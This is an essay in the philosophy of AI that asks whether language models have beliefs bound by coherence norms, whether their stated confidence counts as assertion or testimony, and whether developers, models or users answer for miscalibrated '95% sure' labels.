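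Wilfrid Sellars distinguished what ought to *be* from what someone ought to *do*. A clock's chimes ought to strike on the quarter-hour. The clock has no duty to make them strike, but someone may have a duty to keep it in repair. Similarly, it could be true that a model's 90% confidence ought to match how often it is right, without the model having a duty to make them match.

### Arational and irrational systems

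Hofweber and colleagues think that some language models are themselves subject to norms. They distinguish a toaster, which is *arational* because norms of rationality don't apply to it, from a person with contradictory beliefs, who is *irrational* because the norms apply to her and she falls short. They set aside the thin sense of "rational" in which any intelligent system that works properly is rational, and ask only about a system's internal representations.

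Their main example is *coherence norms*, which concern how beliefs held at the same time should fit together. One such norm forbids believing both that Paris is in France and that it isn't. They raise an objection to applying coherence norms to language models. A model is supposed to learn its training text, and internet text contradicts itself, so a model that learns it well should be incoherent. People, by contrast, learn from a world that contains no contradictions.

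Their answer, like their account of truth, depends on training. They classify purely pre-trained models as arational. But if fine-tuning has made truth the standard for a model's beliefs, contradictory beliefs cannot all meet that standard, so the model ought to be consistent.

Glüer and Wikforss would object to the final step. If a model believes both that Canberra is the capital and that it isn't, one of the beliefs is false and therefore incorrect, but concluding that the model ought to give one up requires a further premise. The standard of truth also gives only limited support to a norm of consistency, since the model could restore consistency by dropping the true belief. Hofweber and colleagues accept that a coherence norm may require a change without specifying which one.

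They don't extend the argument to *updating*, the revision of beliefs in response to evidence, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a current language model. Developers can edit a model's beliefs from outside, but the model isn't then responding to a reason. Coherence norms still apply to the result. If an edit places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model should also place it in Italy.

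It is hard to tell whether a particular model is irrational. An incoherent model may be breaking a coherence norm, or it may be successfully reproducing incoherent text. A companion study led by Peter Hase tried to separate these possibilities by training a new model on partly artificial text with a controlled degree of incoherence. The model's probabilities seemed to track that degree, which Hofweber and colleagues take largely as evidence that rational norms are effective. It could equally be evidence that the model learned its text, because a good predictor would reproduce the proportion of contradictory statements. Existing methods for updating models fell far short of an ideal reasoner.

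### Credence from "yes" and "no"

Coherence norms for degrees of belief require a way to measure them. Hofweber and colleagues propose to ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and define its credence as

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)),

where as(p) is the total probability of all replies that assent to p, such as "yes" and "indeed", and ds(p) is the total for replies that dissent. The ratio ignores evasive replies. It also leaves out replies such as "I am quite sure that p", because researchers may want to test whether a model's expressions of certainty match its credence, and counting them would build part of the answer into the measure. Hofweber and colleagues say that the definition captures only revealed belief and would fail for a model that lies.

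Suppose p is "Sydney is the capital of Australia", and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.20. Its credence in p is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. When asked whether Sydney is *not* the capital, it gives "yes" 0.35 and "no" 0.45, so its credence in not-p is 0.35/0.80, or 0.44. The two credences add up to 1.19, although exactly one of the claims is true.

A traditional way to show what is wrong with this is to turn the credences into prices. Someone with these credences would consider 75 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if Sydney is the capital, and 44 cents for one that pays $1 if it isn't. So she would pay $1.19 for both tickets, which together are certain to pay $1.

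Hofweber and colleagues deliberately allow their measure to give such results. They regard a match between assenting to not-p and dissenting from p as a norm of rationality, not as part of what a credence is, so a mismatch counts against the model. But in this case the measure may be at fault. English speakers who reject a negative statement can say "No" or "Yes, it is". Suppose 0.15 of the model's 0.35 for "yes" belongs to replies that continue "it is the capital". Those replies dissent from not-p, so assent falls to 0.20 and dissent rises to 0.60. The credence in not-p is then 0.25, and the credences in p and not-p add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues consider whether the replies that count as assent might depend on the question. They see no plausible cases, but negative questions seem to be one. Researchers could check by letting the model finish its sentences.

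### What CoherenceBench found

Matta and colleagues built a set of coherence tests called CoherenceBench. In their main experiments, they measured the confidence of one 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in three ways. They asked it to state a probability, compared the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False" when it checked an answer, and sampled 16 answers to see what share agreed. The true-or-false measure has the same form as Hofweber and colleagues' ratio.

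In one test, a model's confidence in competing answers to the same question must add up to 1. On average, the total differed from 1 by 5.1 for stated confidence and by 4.1 for the true-or-false measure. When the model rated answers one at a time, it was often nearly certain of several incompatible ones. The sampling measure passes this test automatically, because the shares of a set of answers always add up to 1.

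Another test uses two-step questions. An invented example is "In what year was the capital of Australia founded?" The researchers compare the model's confidence on the full question with its confidence on the second step alone, "In what year was Canberra founded?" They reason that anyone who gets the full question right must also get the second step right, so confidence in the full question should never be higher. By the sampling measure, confidence in the full question was higher in 31% of cases. Stated confidence was higher in only 4.9%, but mainly because it was nearly always close to 100% on both.

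Matta and colleagues recognise that such a result may mean the model's credences are incoherent, or that the share of sampled answers doesn't reveal them. In their view, either possibility rules out treating the figures as coherent probabilities. They nevertheless describe the 31% as a failure of the model, which goes beyond their evidence. By their own rule, researchers can attribute incoherence to a model's beliefs if the measure passes tests such as giving the same result for a reworded question. Rewording a question changed the sampling measure by 0.16 on average.

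Chance may account for some of the violations. In 16 samples, an answer that a model gives half the time usually appears between 6 and 10 times. If the model gave the answer half the time on both questions, chance alone would make the first count higher than the second in 43% of comparisons. Matta and colleagues found that another kind of violation, sensitivity to wording, increased when they used more samples, and concluded that the violations aren't noise. They did not report the same check for the two-step questions.

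Some violations may not be incoherent, because supplying the answer to the first step makes a question easier only for someone who hadn't got that step wrong. Suppose that a model has a credence of 0.80 that Sydney is Australia's capital and is certain that Sydney was founded in 1788. It should then be about 80% confident that the capital was founded in 1788. When the question names Canberra instead, the model may be only 50% sure of the year, so its confidence falls even though its credences are coherent.

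The results on calibration are also less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes violations in measures that appear well calibrated, but in the main experiment the root-mean-square calibration error was 0.25 for sampling and at least 0.70 for the other two measures. The abstract also reports that common ways of reducing calibration error leave structural violations unchanged. Yet telling a small Llama model to reason step by step reduced its calibration error by 22% and its inconsistency on two-step questions by 41%, though its sensitivity to rewording hardly changed. Of two larger models compared, the one with additional training from human feedback had a slightly lower calibration error but was 15% more inconsistent on two-step questions.

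### Norms as a condition of belief

Hofweber and colleagues first establish that a model has beliefs and then ask whether norms apply to them. The philosopher Camila Hernandez Flowerman instead starts from the norms of belief and concludes that language models have no beliefs. She distinguishes three views. Some philosophers deny that there are any norms of belief. *Mere constitutivists* accept such a norm, but only as a trivial or purely conceptual matter, just as moving diagonally is part of the concept of a chess bishop. *Normativists* hold that the norm has a stronger kind of authority. She argues that, on either of the last two views, language models can't have beliefs or intentions because of their structure.

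An argument of this kind needs two premises, that every believer is subject to the norm and that language models are not. Normativism supports both fairly naturally if being subject to the norm means that others can fault you for breaking it. Mere constitutivism seems to give less reason to exclude models. If it is only a conceptual truth that a belief is correct when its content is true, a model needs only a state with that standard to have a belief, and training might produce one. To exclude models, the constitutivist would have to require more, such as an ability to recognise the standard and correct oneself by it. But that requirement might also exclude dogs and infants. Those who agree with Glüer and Wikforss can avoid the argument by attributing beliefs to a model without attributing any obligations to it.

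*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that the everyday practice of attributing mental states provides some reason to attribute them to language models, provided the states are metaphysically undemanding. It includes beliefs, desires and knowledge among these states, and recommends more caution about consciousness. A normativist would deny that belief is so undemanding. The disagreement is therefore at least partly about what belief is, and further experiments on models may not resolve it.

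### Assertion and sanction

A model that outputs "Sydney is the capital, and I'm 95% sure" appears to be making an assertion. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that a system can make assertions only if its outputs have a descriptive function and the agents it interacts with can sanction it. They derive the second condition from the idea that assertion is a social practice with norms. Pre-trained models don't meet the first condition. Models fine-tuned for correctness or faithfulness to sources may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that they still can't be sanctioned.

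Developers penalise errors all the time, but this does not by itself show that they sanction models. If a model says "Sydney" and its developer retrains it to say "Canberra", the error becomes less likely to happen again. A fine can have the same effect, but so can adjusting a clock that runs slow, which is not a sanction.

A fine, unlike a repair, gives a person a reason to behave differently. A witness may tell the truth because she expects to lose people's trust if she is caught lying. Retraining can change a model whether or not it anticipates the change, and Hofweber and colleagues likewise describe fine-tuning as something that happens to a model from outside. The person who received the false answer also usually can't retrain the model. She can press a "thumbs down" button, but the company decides whether her rating affects the weights. If the company then replaces the model, it is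 unclear whether the system that made the mistake has been penalized.

A rebuke during the conversation is closer to a sanction. A user who writes, "That was wrong, and I missed my flight because of it," is addressing the system that gave the answer, and it may apologise and express less confidence in its next answers. But in a chatbot without lasting memory, the effect ends with the conversation, and the chatbot loses no standing that it cares about. Butlin and Viebahn's conclusion is therefore plausible for such systems, but it would be harder to defend for a system that remembered its mistakes and adjusted its answers to keep people's trust.

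Retraining may instead help a model meet the condition of descriptive function, by selecting outputs because they are correct. It could do the same for the kind of belief that mere constitutivism describes. But if normativists require that others be able to hold a believer to account, retraining is no more adequate for belief than for assertion.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, gives a different reason for denying that models can assert anything. In the central cases, he argues, people pass on knowledge by cooperating, which requires *discursive respect*, a disposition to take a conversational partner's goal into account when deciding what to say. He claims that we owe this respect to anyone who cooperates with us in this way, and concludes that current language models lack it because we don't owe it to them. An opponent might reply that a model has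 a simple form of this respect if it reliably adapts its answers to what a user wants to know. She could then say either that we owe the model something or that so simple a form of respect doesn't create an obligation. Retraining can produce the helpful behaviour, but the dispute is over whether that behaviour amounts to respect.

Almotahari suggests that models may transmit knowledge as reliable clocks do. He borrows Edward Craig's distinction between an *informant*, who tells us something, and an *indicator*, which we can observe to learn something. If a chatbot is an indicator, its "95% sure" is a reading, and checking the chatbot's calibration is the natural way to decide how far to trust that reading.

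### Stated confidence as testimony

*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models* (2026) defends nearly the opposite view. It accepts calibration as a test for signals that resemble measurements, such as token probabilities, but calls it a category error to treat "I'm 95% sure" the same way. The paper argues that stated confidence is testimony, and that we should judge a witness by her reasons and by how she responds to *defeaters*, considerations that undermine her claim. A good witness who has named Sydney as Australia's capital becomes less confident when a user points out that the country's parliament sits in Canberra, but a user who merely repeats "Are you sure?" gives her no new reason to change her mind.

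The paper applies this to models that answer questions about images. It proposes that a model's confidence should fit the reasons it gives, respond to defeaters and be consistent across images and text. In a small demonstration, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 30 images under conditions that included visual noise, partly hidden objects, challenges in text and pressure without argument. It gave specific visual reasons for its answers, but when the images were mildly degraded, its confidence stayed near the maximum even as the evidence it cited became weaker.

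Calibration can miss this fault. A model that says "80% sure" about every photograph is perfectly calibrated overall if it is right about 80% of them, even if it ignores blur. But an evaluator can detect this by checking the blurred photographs separately, so calibration within well-chosen groups can reveal some failures to respond to defeaters. Testimony can also properly be assessed for calibration, since a weather forecaster's "30% chance of rain" is testimony, and meteorologists check such forecasts against how often it rains.

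Calibration can't establish that a model's confidence depends on the reasons it gives. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested this in Qwen3-VL-8B. The model describes an image, reasons about it, answers, and then rates its confidence in its vision and its reasoning from 0 to 10. The researchers varied parts of the text that came before the ratings and measured how much the distribution of ratings changed. In the original model, about 64% to 73% of the vision ratings hardly changed. After training for calibration, about 70% to 79% hardly changed. A model can learn to give better calibrated ratings while its written reasons affect those ratings slightly less.

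Whether this makes the model a bad witness or no witness depends partly on whether testimony requires accountability. Responding to a defeater happens within a conversation and doesn't require retraining. A developer can teach a model to respond better by retraining it, but this teaching isn't a sanction. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) holds that accountability is essential. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, it argues that asserting a claim is an action and that only moral agents can give and evaluate reasons in discourse. If machines can't be responsible for their actions, they can't be accountable for the epistemic value of their outputs either. A machine's "assertion" can then justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for it.

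That is a strict requirement. A young child who says the kitchen is on fire gives us an excellent reason to leave the house, although nobody has accepted responsibility for her claim. Sparrow et al. could reply that we treat the child as an indicator, like a smoke alarm. But she can also answer questions about what she saw and withdraw her claim when shown it was only steam, so being able to respond to reasons may not require full moral responsibility.

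### Who can be bound

A norm can't bind the signal itself, because a signal can't consider reasons or act differently. An internal value of 0.80 may be incorrect, and a fault in the network may have produced it. If it ought to have been 0.40, that is the sense in which a clock ought to chime on the hour, and any duty belongs to something other than the signal.

The system is a better candidate, at least for rational criticism. If a model has beliefs, notices that two of them conflict and can revise one, we can call it irrational for leaving both in place. We can do this without blaming it, just as we can recognise that a small child is reasoning badly without holding her responsible. But a number that breaks the rules of probability isn't enough to support the criticism, because the 0.75 and 0.44 in the example could come from a model that ignores a conflict or from a researcher who misread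 "yes". Blame for a false assertion requires more, and Butlin and Viebahn's condition about sanction is a serious obstacle to blaming current chatbots.

Developers can clearly be bound, since they can measure the errors, choose the training and decide whether to release the model. It is less clear what they are answerable for. Butlin and Viebahn discuss *proxy assertions*, which AI systems can generate on behalf of human agents, as when a company uses a chatbot to announce its refund policy. Sparrow et al. warn against holding individuals responsible for claims they never asserted. If a chatbot gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, it would be strange to accuse an employee of asserting it, since perhaps nobody at the company has ever considered the question. But the company can know how often its product is wrong when it labels an answer "95% sure". If it gives a million answers this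 label and only 70% are right, 300,000 are wrong, where the label would lead users to expect 50,000. A developer who knows this and does nothing can be at fault even if they have no view about any of the answers.

A user has her own duty only to the extent that she can check the answer or find out how reliable the model is. If she has read that the answers the product gives with 95% confidence are right 70% of the time, she has no excuse for treating one as nearly certain when a mistake would be serious. If the company has hidden that record, the company is mainly at fault. But once she tells a friend in her own words that Sydney is the capital of Australia, she has made an assertion, and the friend can ask her how she knows.
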